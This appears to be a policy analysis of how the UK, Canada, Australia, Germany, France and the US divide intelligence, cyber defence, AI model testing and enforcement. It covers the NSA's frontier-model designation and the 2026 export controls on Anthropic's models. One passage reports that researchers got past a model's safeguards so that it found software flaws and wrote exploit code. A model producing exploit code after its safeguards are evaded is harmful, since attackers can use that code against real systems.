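If the AI Security Center had intelligence about the planned theft, it could be the most useful body before it happened. It could warn the developer that spies were approaching its engineers, recommend requiring two people to open the store of model weights, and offer to run a mock attack or help with staff checks. The developer could refuse all of this. If the developer agreed, CAISI could test the model and show how much a thief could do with it once the safeguards were gone. If the tests showed that the model could break into well-defended networks, that would be a good reason to spend more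 on guarding it.

The EU AI Office could demand the developer's security records and fine it for inadequate protection before any theft. The office probably wouldn't know about the bribed engineer, but it could force the developer to fix the weakness that let someone get in with one password. California's attorney general could sue if the developer had promised two-person control in its framework and never introduced it.

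The copying might take only hours. If the developer noticed and asked for help, the centre could compare the traffic's destination with addresses it knew the foreign service used, and tell the developer what to block. It would have no right to enter the developer's network uninvited. CAISI's testers have no role in stopping an intruder. The AI Office could issue an urgent order to keep the model off the European market, but that would not interrupt the copying. State officials would probably not yet know about the copying. The FBI, which investigates espionage and computer crime, would be more useful at this stage than any regulator.

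Afterwards, the centre could help identify the thief, look for signs that the foreign service was using the model, and warn other developers how it was stolen. CAISI could test what the model can do without its safeguards, so that hospitals and power companies would know what to prepare for, but neither body could make the developer disclose the theft.

The law could require the developer to tell the AI Office about the theft of a model's weights. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes "serious harm to property", which arguably covers stolen weights, and the EU's code of practice asks its signatories for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. The Office could then demand records, require better protection and begin proceedings. The developer might answer that no reasonable defence would have stopped a determined spy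 service. That argument would be strong if the spies had used an unknown software flaw, but weak if they had needed only a single password to reach the weights.

In California, the developer would not have to report the theft unless it caused death or injury, though the attorney general could still sue if the developer had broken a security promise. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would apply only if the theft met the state's definition of a critical safety incident. In Illinois, auditors might examine what went wrong in the next annual audit.

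The threat of penalties gives a developer a reason to protect its model weights. If the weights are stolen anyway, the same threat discourages the developer from sharing details, even with the NSA, unless the law stops regulators from reusing them. No fine or directive would recover the weights, because a foreign intelligence service that stole them could keep copies anywhere.

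## How other countries divide the work

Any government that wants to prevent such a theft has to decide who warns the developer, who tests the model and who can punish weak security. The United States made a spy agency largely responsible for warning developers. Britain, Canada and Australia did much the same, while Germany and France keep cyber defence outside their intelligence services. These last five countries have all set up separate bodies to test AI models, though some have closer ties to security officials or regulators than others.

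### The United Kingdom

GCHQ is the British counterpart of the NSA. Section 3 of the *Intelligence Services Act 1994* gives it two functions. It may "monitor, make use of or interfere with" electronic emissions and the equipment that produces them, which covers interception and hacking. The agency also gives "advice and assistance" on cryptography and other ways of protecting information. People in the field call this combination of spying and protection in one agency a dual mission.

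The Act restricts GCHQ's spying much more than its advice. GCHQ may gather intelligence only for national security, for the country's economic well-being in relation to people abroad, or to help prevent or detect serious crime. The Act does not limit its advice to these purposes, and a later amendment lets GCHQ advise other organisations or even "the general public". GCHQ can therefore help a games company protect its chatbot without showing that national security is at stake. The Act does not mention AI, but model weights are information like any other. The Act gives GCHQ no power to make anyone follow its advice.

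The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which opened in 2016, is the part of GCHQ that deals with the public. The government created it by reorganising existing teams so that companies would have one place to call. Section 3 does not mention the NCSC, and a company that reports a break-in to it is legally reporting to GCHQ. Section 4 requires GCHQ's Director to ensure that the agency obtains and discloses information only as far as its functions require, but it does not distinguish between the two functions.

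In November 2023 the NCSC and its American counterpart CISA published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. The guidelines cover the design, development, deployment and daily operation of an AI system. The NSA's 2024 sheet on deployment refers companies that build models to these guidelines.

In January 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the civilian ministry that runs the AI Security Institute, turned this advice into a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. The code has 13 principles and assigns tasks to developers, the organisations that operate AI systems and those that look after the data. It separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). The government took the code to ETSI, a European standards body whose members include companies and public authorities. ETSI published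 a technical specification based on it in 2025 (TS 104 223) and later a full European standard (EN 304 223).

None of these steps made the advice compulsory, but they made it easier for others to use. A Spanish hospital might hesitate to write recommendations from GCHQ, a British spy agency, into a contract, but it can cite a numbered provision of a European standard and ask the supplier to show how it complies. The process also gave companies a chance to object to measures that would not work, which they don't necessarily get when security agencies write guidance among themselves.

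GCHQ also takes part in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in November 2024 with about £8 million of initial funding. Its partners include the NCSC, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, the AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the universities of Oxford and Belfast. They study how attackers use AI and how to protect AI systems. Its aim resembles that of the research test bed that Congress cut from the NSA centre's statute, although the British laboratory is a partnership between institutions. No act of Parliament requires the government to maintain it or protects its researchers' right to publish.

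The AI Security Institute has a different minister from GCHQ, which answers to the Foreign Secretary, but the two bodies work together, as they did on the design of the Zero Energy network. The institute measures how well a model can hack, and the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, advises hospitals and companies on defending themselves. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, note that the AI Security Institute has priority access to computing power and pays better than the rest of the civil service.

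Neither British body can fine an AI developer. Britain has no equivalent of the EU AI Office, so existing regulators enforce the rules in their own fields. The Information Commissioner, for example, can fine a company that protects personal data badly. Model weights are not usually personal data, so a developer that let a foreign state steal them might not have broken any rule the Commissioner enforces.

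### Canada

Canada's statute is more explicit than Britain's about the two missions. The *Communications Security Establishment Act* (2019) makes the Communications Security Establishment (CSE) responsible for collecting foreign signals intelligence and names it the country's "technical authority" on cyber security. CSE may also attack foreign systems to "degrade, disrupt, influence, respond to or interfere with" what foreign states and groups are doing.

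CSE's defensive task is to provide "advice, guidance and services" that help protect the federal government's systems and any others the defence minister designates as "of importance to the Government of Canada". The minister could designate a Canadian AI developer's data centre, or AI developers as a class, by an order that is exempt from the usual procedure for regulations. Designation allows CSE to help but does not oblige the company to do anything. CSE also needs the minister's authorisation if the work would otherwise break the law or intrude on privacy, and for a private network it must have the owner's written request.

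The Act has a safeguard that section 3 of the British law lacks. CSE may not direct its intelligence, cyber security or hacking activities at "a Canadian or at any person in Canada", and a company incorporated in Canada counts as a Canadian. CSE therefore may not spy on a Toronto developer to find out how capable its next model is. The ban does not apply when CSE helps the police or the domestic security service, because it then works under their powers and warrants. CSE may also test "products, software and systems" for vulnerabilities despite the ban, which would presumably let it examine any AI model on sale in Canada.

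Defensive work can intrude on privacy. To spot an attack on a ministry's network, Canada's Communications Security Establishment (CSE) must examine traffic that includes emails from ordinary people who write to the ministry. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, an independent watchdog, found in its *Review of CSE's network-based solutions and related cybersecurity & information assurance activities* that such work is "often intrusive" and affects important privacy interests. The same problem would arise if CSE monitored an AI company's servers for thieves, because those servers hold customers' conversations with the model.

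The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which has signed several of the joint guides on AI with the NSA, is part of the Communications Security Establishment. The government put its AI testing body, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, in the industry department instead. The institute launched in November 2024 with a budget of C$50 million over five years, and much of its research takes place through a research charity and the National Research Council. It is far smaller than the British institute. It shares the initials CAISI with the American centre, which makes joint announcements confusing.

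### Australia

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) collects foreign signals intelligence, carries out offensive cyber operations and defends Australian networks (ASD, 2024). The Intelligence Services Act 2001 sets out these functions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, which led the April 2026 guidance on AI agents, is part of ASD. As in Britain, a company that asks the centre for advice is dealing with the country's signals intelligence agency.

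Under Australian law, ASD can help any federal or state authority and any foreigner, but it can help other Australians only if the help has some connection with trade between states or countries, or with telecommunications. This unusual restriction probably exists because the constitution lets the federal parliament make laws only on listed subjects, including these two. It hardly matters for AI security, because almost any company that offers a model over the internet meets both conditions.

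Canada bans CSE from directing its own operations at Canadians, but Australia allows ASD to produce intelligence on Australians with a minister's permission. The minister must first be satisfied that the person is probably involved in an activity listed in the legislation, such as acting for a foreign power. In Australia, an engineer suspected of passing model weights to a foreign service could therefore become a target of the same agency that advises the engineer's employer on security.

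Australia also gives its signals agency more power than the other two countries do to act without the owner's consent. Under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, the government can ask ASD to intervene in a company's computers during a serious cyber incident if the company is unwilling or unable to deal with it. The power is a last resort and needs the agreement of the Prime Minister and the defence minister. It covers only critical infrastructure, which includes some large data centres, so whether it would apply to an AI developer depends on what the developer runs and for whom. The NSA has no comparable power over an AI company. However, Australian law limits how ASD may reuse what companies tell it about cyber incidents.

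In November 2025 the Australian government announced an Australian AI Safety Institute within the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Its job is to test advanced models and advise ministers and existing regulators, who enforce general laws such as those on privacy and consumer protection. Australia closely followed Britain in giving security to a signals agency and testing to a civilian department.

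### Germany

Germany used to have a similar arrangement for codes. During the Cold War, its central cipher office belonged to the foreign intelligence service, the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND). The government turned the office into a central agency for information security in 1989, and a 1990 law created the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which opened under the interior ministry in January 1991. The BND continued to collect foreign intelligence, so a German company that reports a weakness in its systems to the BSI is not reporting it to the foreign intelligence service.

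Germany only partly separates the BSI from its intelligence services. German law lets the BSI support the police and the intelligence services, including the BND, where this helps to prevent or investigate attacks on computer systems. The interior ministry oversees both the BSI and the domestic intelligence service, so one minister is responsible for an agency that wants security flaws repaired and another that might sometimes prefer to exploit them.

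On 8 June 2026 Germany's National Security Council, which has coordinated security policy since the summer of 2025 (Zinn, 2026), decided to create an AI Safety and Security Institute. The issue had gained attention during a public debate over whether attackers might use Anthropic's Claude Mythos against German banks, according to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026). Die Zeit reported that the institute would assess risks from AI and check whether German laws are adequate for a crisis (*Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026).

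Germany's institute formally started work in Berlin on 31 August, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). The digital and interior ministries set it up jointly, according to the business site invest-in.berlin. For now it is a "virtual" institution that relies on two existing agencies. The BSI handles security, and the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy, handles safety. Few governments have built the distinction between security and safety so directly into an organisation. The split will be awkward for cases that involve both, such as an AI agent that breaks into a network without anyone telling it to.

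The institute's mandate is purely non-regulatory, but both of its hosts are regulators. The BSI can enforce rules on information security, and the Federal Network Agency is at the centre of Germany's enforcement of the EU's AI Act. Pralle and colleagues worry that developers will therefore be less open with the institute. Suppose a developer lets the institute test an unreleased model and admits during the tests that its weights are poorly protected. If staff at the Federal Network Agency learn of this, the agency could ask the European Commission to use its powers against the developer, which could lead to a fine. The agency could do so only if this was necessary and proportionate for its own work under the Act.

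As a remedy, they suggest letting the institute share general findings about AI risks with the two agencies, but no confidential information about a particular developer. This would be hard to arrange while the agencies' own staff do the institute's work. Some industry groups want the institute to be clearly separate from both agencies. The BSI has at least publicly described the institute as non-regulatory, which developers can cite if the practice differs. A statute limiting what the agencies may do with the information would reassure developers more.

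The government intends to expand the institute in a second phase but has not decided on its legal form or permanent location. One proposal is a company wholly owned by the state, modelled on SPRIND, the federal agency that funds risky innovation. A special law allows SPRIND to pay above the normal public scale when it has compelling reasons, and to carry part of its budget over into the next year. Both freedoms would help an institute that has to compete with AI companies for staff. But as Pralle and colleagues point out, they come from the special law, so registering the institute as a company would not provide them.

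The German institute's scope is also unsettled. The National Security Council's decision seems to concern mainly the cyber risks from advanced models, but later announcements suggest a wider remit that includes AI's opportunities. Several proposals would extend it to biological and chemical weapons and the loss of human control over AI. Until the institute can do this work itself, Germany will depend heavily on what foreign institutes are willing to share.

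### France

France's cyber security agency, ANSSI, answers to the prime minister and is not an intelligence service. Its 2009 founding decree, reproduced by the law firm Lexing, attached it to the secretary general for national defence, who works under the prime minister and whose office is now the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN). The government confirmed this arrangement in a reply to a member of parliament (Assemblée nationale, *Question écrite n° 85742*). France's foreign intelligence service, by contrast, belongs to the defence ministry.

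ANSSI's page *Artificial intelligence (AI)* lists its own security recommendations for generative AI systems, an approach to AI based on assessing cyber risks, and several documents written with foreign partners, including one from May 2026 on inventories of the components in AI systems. The NSA gives much the same kind of advice. But unlike the NSA's centre, ANSSI has the legal power to inspect the networks of operators that France considers vital, such as power companies, and check that they follow compulsory security rules. An AI developer would come under this power only if it were such an operator.

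The SGDSN brings ANSSI together with the foreign and domestic intelligence services in a committee known as the C4, which also includes the military's cyber command, the defence procurement agency and the foreign ministry. If the foreign intelligence service learned that hackers were planning to steal from a French AI company, it could tell ANSSI through the C4, and ANSSI could warn the company. Britain needs no such committee to pass a warning from GCHQ's intelligence staff to the NCSC, because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, though the two may still have to argue about whether the warning would expose a source.

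France tests AI models through the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA), which it launched on 31 January 2025. The government created no new legal entity for INESIA, according to Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025). The institute is an agreement to work to a common plan among four existing bodies: ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms for regulators. LNE (2025) reports having carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over 15 years, so INESIA could draw on existing testing experience.

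In France, the SGDSN and the economy ministry's directorate for business jointly steer INESIA. This gives the SGDSN, a national security body, more say over AI testing than such bodies have in Britain, where the institute belongs entirely to a civilian department. But France keeps its cyber defenders further from its spies than Britain does, so it is difficult to rank the two countries on a single scale from "civilian" to "security".

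INESIA's research reflects the mix of organisations behind it. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA*, published on 7 December 2026, lists work on hacking, AI agents, knowledge useful for biological and chemical weapons, and how models respond to competing narratives in public debate. The last subject is related to the French government's efforts to detect foreign propaganda, which the SGDSN also handles. On the same day, ANSSI, Inria and PEReN published a technical report on evaluating AI for cyber security. In 2027 the institute plans to improve its testing methods, build French expertise in attacking models and follow up on the diagnosis of incidents.

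France and Germany differ most on regulation. Germany presents its institute as separate from the enforcement of the AI Act, whereas one of the stated tasks of France's INESIA is to support the Act. Inria described this as a major difference from other countries' institutes, because INESIA was to develop measurements for the Act's requirements on accuracy, cyber security and transparency, and to cover ordinary AI systems as well as the most advanced ones. This gives regulators tests designed by people who understand the technology, but developers may be less open with testers who also help the regulator, as Pralle and colleagues fear in Germany. INESIA can reduce this problem by giving regulators its methods but not individual companies' results, though its public description includes no commitment to do so.

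### The five arrangements compared

The table lists the main bodies. For Germany and France, the enforcement column starts with the EU AI Office because that office supervises the developers of general-purpose models in both countries.

| | Who collects intelligence | Who advises on AI security | Who tests models | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United Kingdom** | GCHQ | NCSC, part of GCHQ | AI Security Institute, in the technology department | Existing regulators, in their own fields |
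| **Canada** | CSE | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of CSE | Canadian AI Safety Institute, in the industry department | Existing regulators, in their own fields |
| **Australia** | ASD | Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of ASD | Australian AI Safety Institute, in the industry department | Existing regulators, in their own fields |
| **Germany** | BND | BSI | AI Safety and Security Institute, for now run by the BSI and the Federal Network Agency | EU AI Office; Federal Network Agency for other parts of the AI Act; BSI for information security |
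| **France** | Foreign and domestic intelligence services | ANSSI | INESIA, steered by the SGDSN and the economy ministry | EU AI Office; national authorities for other parts of the AI Act; ANSSI for vital operators' networks |

The relationship between spying and defence is mostly set by law. Their parliaments gave GCHQ, CSE and ASD both functions, and a minister cannot remove either by reorganising government. A British government could still create a civilian cyber agency and send companies there, but GCHQ would keep its legal power to advise them. Canada's ban on targeting Canadians, Australia's rules on ministerial permission and the BSI's separate existence are also set by law. France's arrangement is easier to change, because the government created ANSSI by decree and can amend the decree without a vote in parliament.

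Where an AI institute sits in government is nearly always an organisational choice. Ministers in all five countries created their institutes without a dedicated statute, and could merge them, move them or give them to a security agency in much the same way. This is also true of CAISI in the United States. A developer that trusts a civilian institute therefore has little legal assurance that it will still be civilian when the next model is ready.

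No published study seems to show that any of these designs protects AI systems better than the others. Vincent Strubel, ANSSI's director, made the clearest claim of success when he told members of parliament in May 2026 that the French model had proved effective by clearly separating attack from defence while coordinating the two (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 67*, 2026). He did not compare it with a country that combines them. By his own figures, ANSSI dealt with about 1,360 incidents in both 2024 and 2025, but data thefts rose by around half. Such numbers depend on how many attackers there are and how many victims come forward, so they are weak evidence about where to place an agency.

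The French government was reorganising at the time. Two weeks before Strubel spoke, the prime minister had responded to a series of data thefts by announcing a new digital authority, which another Assemblée nationale record describes as a merger of two government directorates. Ministries with careless passwords will lose data whether or not their defenders work alongside spies, so the thefts don't refute Strubel's claim.

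Britain's institute has a stronger record of testing unreleased models than its newer counterparts. This could be because it is a civilian body with a signals agency close by, but it also started earlier, has more money than most and works in the city where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. Even so, Pralle and colleagues cite recent reports that it too has struggled to get access to models before release.

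Better evidence would come from comparing how often developers accept help from each country's defenders, and how long a warning takes to reach a company after spies learn of a threat. Governments publish neither figure. The second phase of Germany's plan may provide a small test. If the institute leaves the BSI and the Federal Network Agency and developers then start sharing more, regulators' involvement was probably part of what had held them back.

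## The NSA's power to designate frontier models

None of those five governments appears to have asked its signals agency to decide which commercial AI models are dangerous. President Trump gave the NSA that job in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026. The order falls somewhere between defending AI systems and regulating them. The NSA's Director judges a company's product against a secret standard, much as a regulator might, but the company doesn't have to do anything in response. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used a different law to send Anthropic a letter that took two of its models off the market. That letter, which the NSA did not write, is part of the dispute over the agency's new role.

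### How the order came about

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding unknown flaws in software that the company did not release it to the public. Anthropic gave a preview to about 150 organisations involved in cyber defence so they could fix the flaws before criminals or foreign states found them, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos's abilities, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported. The Trump administration, which had cancelled President Biden's AI order on its first day in office, now had to decide whether companies could release such models whenever they liked.

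One idea was to have a working group of executives and officials design oversight of new models, possibly including a formal government review. Some officials preferred giving the government first access but no power to block a release, which is close to what Trump eventually signed.

Officials also disagreed about who should do the testing. The Commerce Department's CAISI already had agreements with developers. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, proposed a new evaluation centre in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American spy agencies. Uren thought the intelligence agencies should contribute what they know about hacking but should not be responsible for all the testing. AI companies also worry that their models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and the NSA has no special expertise in those.

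Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, similarly said it would be "insane" for the intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that can hack, but he also wanted a role for Commerce, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The order gave the security side most of what it wanted. The NSA got the main decision and Commerce became one of several departments consulted, though the order created no centre under the Director of National Intelligence.

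The last dispute was over how long the government would have with each model. An earlier draft gave it 90 days. In May, Trump called off the signing hours before the planned ceremony and told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI czar until March, reportedly led the opposition. He dropped it after officials cut the period to 30 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Sacks called the cut a "game changer" because companies could now take part "without delaying new model releases".

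### Section 3, step by step

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the system. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and NIST, among others. The Brennan Center pointed out that CISA had lost a third of its staff and that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead on AI risks. The NSA therefore probably did much of the technical work.

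The system starts with a "classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", a phrase the order does not define. The tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a nerve agent but is poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, notes that developers may not be able to tell in advance whether a model will qualify, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria, though it usually can when a federal agency sets a standard.

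The agencies then set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The text is unclear about what the NSA Director decides. The White House text of the order has a sentence about setting the threshold and sharing test results with developers, followed by "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". This could mean that he sets the threshold, or that he decides whether a particular model exceeds it. Senator Ted Budd offers a third reading in his letter to the White House, in which the Director decides when to share results (Office of Senator Budd).

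Most lawyers and journalists use the second reading, as does WSGR Data Advisor, the blog of the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The ambiguity could matter because a later clause has developers ask "the Federal Government", not the Director, whether a model qualifies. On the first reading, CISA or CAISI could apply a threshold set by the Director. On any reading, the Director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and the head of CISA, but doesn't need their agreement.

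Participation is voluntary for the developer. It may ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to "appropriate" protection for the developer's secrets and limits on how officials use the model. The order leaves the details of those protections for later, and Ropes & Gray advised developers to examine them closely before agreeing.

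The developer and the government may also jointly choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A power company could use it to find flaws in its own control systems before an attacker has the same tool. A security firm with early access could sell services that its competitors can't yet offer. The order also directs CISA to offer security tools to hospitals, banks and utilities. These tools may include covered models, so designation can bring a model new users as well as scrutiny.

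Section 3 ends with a clause that rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. Because the clause begins "Nothing in this section", it does not limit what officials may do under other laws, and section 5 of the order expressly preserves those powers. WSGR Data Advisor noted in June that the clause "does not speak to export controls" and called a designated model "a strong candidate" for them. Section 5 also prevents anyone from using the order itself as grounds for a lawsuit, so a developer who thought that officials had turned the framework into a licence would have to sue under some other law.

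Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck, a software security company, called voluntary review "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress", according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*. He may be right that no statute clearly lets the government demand a model for testing. But the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to require information from developers. A government that can stop people from using a model also has less need to demand a copy of it.

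### When the 30 days run

Under the order, the access period comes before developers plan to release their models "to other trusted partners", which can be much earlier than public release. Many accounts misstate this. Breaking Defense described the period as 30 days "prior to publication", and Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) described it as up to 30 days before a model's "wider release".

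Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 March and to the public on 1 May. The government's 30 days would begin on 30 January and end when the banks get the model. The mistaken reading counts back from the public release, so the 30 days would begin on 1 April, a month after the banks had started using the model. The order sets no limit on the time between the partners' release and the public one, so a company could follow the framework and still keep its model from the public for three months.

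This means Sacks may be only partly right that the shorter period avoids delay. The 30 days themselves probably won't delay a release, because developers already spend weeks testing a model beforehand. OpenAI, for example, spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6, and government testers could have worked at the same time. A longer delay is more likely to come from the stage when only trusted partners have the model.

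The order also has no rule for cases where the 30 days run out before the tests are finished, or where the testers and the developer disagree about how dangerous the model is. On 16 June, the Brennan Center published its conclusion that the developer could apparently release the model anyway, but might fear legal or financial retaliation. By then, Anthropic's customers had been without two models for four days.

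### The export controls on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of cyber defenders. On 12 June, the government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

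The letter could apply to foreigners inside the United States because American export law treats sharing controlled technology with them as a "deemed export", even if nothing crosses a border. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality as they logged in, so it turned both models off for everyone.

Commerce did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets Commerce privately inform a company that it needs a licence for exports that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent chipmakers such letters about particular customers in China. It had never used one to bar every foreigner from a product that previously had no export restrictions.

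The dispute began when researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called this a narrow technique that revealed only minor flaws. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all releases of leading models.

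Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI. If that is correct, barring foreigners from Fable 5 denied them little that they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested its safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The company had an interest in this account, but it named the models it tested, so others could check. There is less evidence for the government's account, which comes from an unnamed senior official who told FOX Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls and damaged trust (FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

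Some observers suspected that Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon was another motive for the export controls. In February the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Allies of the administration denied any connection, and no public evidence proves one. But because Commerce gave no detailed reasons, Anthropic's competitors could not tell whether to worry about their safeguards or their relations with the government.

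Commerce eased the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. In return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick added that Commerce could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

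Nothing public shows that the NSA took part in any of this. Lutnick's letter of 26 June refers to "the Covered Models", probably as shorthand for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and not as a reference to the similar term in the executive order. The agencies had until 1 August to finish the classified tests, so the Director is unlikely to have designated either model by June. DiMolfetta reported that the controls caused parts of the NSA itself to lose access to Mythos 5 temporarily.

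### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still restricted. Cairncross's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

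OpenAI agreed, and began a limited preview on 26 June. About 20 partners got access, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*. It is unclear how much control the government had over the list. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government, which does not imply that officials had to approve them.

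Altman later described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials*, 2026). The Commerce Department's AI standards body evaluated the models before officials cleared them, according to *OpenAI wins Trump administration approval to broadly launch its GPT-5.6 models Thursday* (2026), an article on the e-commerce news site Shopifreaks that draws on Axios. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026), and the public got the models two days later.

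The preview lasted only 13 days, but OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. It had gone along with the request as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". This suggests OpenAI expected that refusing would slow the launch, even though no law required it to wait for approval.

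### The unpublished framework and the NSA's own part

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final and that companies would discuss it at the White House the next day, but gave no details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The tests and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is not, but the White House did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Smaller developers therefore had to decide whether to build towards a process they had possibly not seen.

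The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute because it depends on American companies for most of the leading models it tests.

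The White House told developers in August that the testing programme would leave out models with published weights, an exception the order does not make. A check before release would be most useful for these models, because nobody can recall them afterwards. But the administration wants American open models to spread around the world in competition with Chinese ones, and a month of government testing might slow them down.

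The NSA has been much less visible than Commerce or the White House. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, expressed the wish for access to "all" models at a conference in August. This may be less sweeping than it sounds because, as DiMolfetta pointed out, "access" could mean using a model through a company's ordinary service, running a copy on government computers, or testing it for security. Kosiba didn't say whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model.

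A potentially more serious report in December alleged that the NSA had asked American AI companies to pause or narrow their research on cryptography, the field in which the agency has most at stake. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, wrote on 8 December that the agency did not say whether it had done so. If the NSA did make the request, this would be the first publicly reported case of the agency itself, rather than another part of the government, asking AI developers to hold back. The request would also be unrelated to designation, since section 3 covers finished or nearly finished models, not lines of research.

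The table separates these actions by the body that took them.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Body responsible | Could the company legally refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | No |
| June | Asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | Office of the National Cyber Director and White House science office | Yes |
| 30 June | Lifted the controls on Anthropic after it made commitments | Commerce Department | Yes, but Commerce could have kept the controls |
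| July | Gave OpenAI a "green light" | Trump administration, after talks with the Commerce and Treasury Secretaries | Yes, since OpenAI needed no formal approval |
| By August | Completed the tests and voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA, under the order | Yes |
| August | Sought access to "all" models | NSA | Yes |
| December | Reportedly asked companies to limit cryptography research | NSA, which did not say whether it had | Yes, as far as is known |

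### Designation under the five-part test

Regulation requires a duty on a private party, a law that authorises the duty, and a penalty for refusing. Designation alone has none of these. A developer whose model the Director designates may release it immediately without telling anyone. The President cited no particular statute for section 3, only his general authority under the Constitution and the laws. The order attaches no penalty to declining the voluntary steps.

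Designation does badly on both questions about fairness, because the developer cannot read the standard and the order provides no appeal. These problems matter less while the label has no consequences. Keeping the label secret may also protect the developer a little, because customers and insurers can't react to a label they don't know about.

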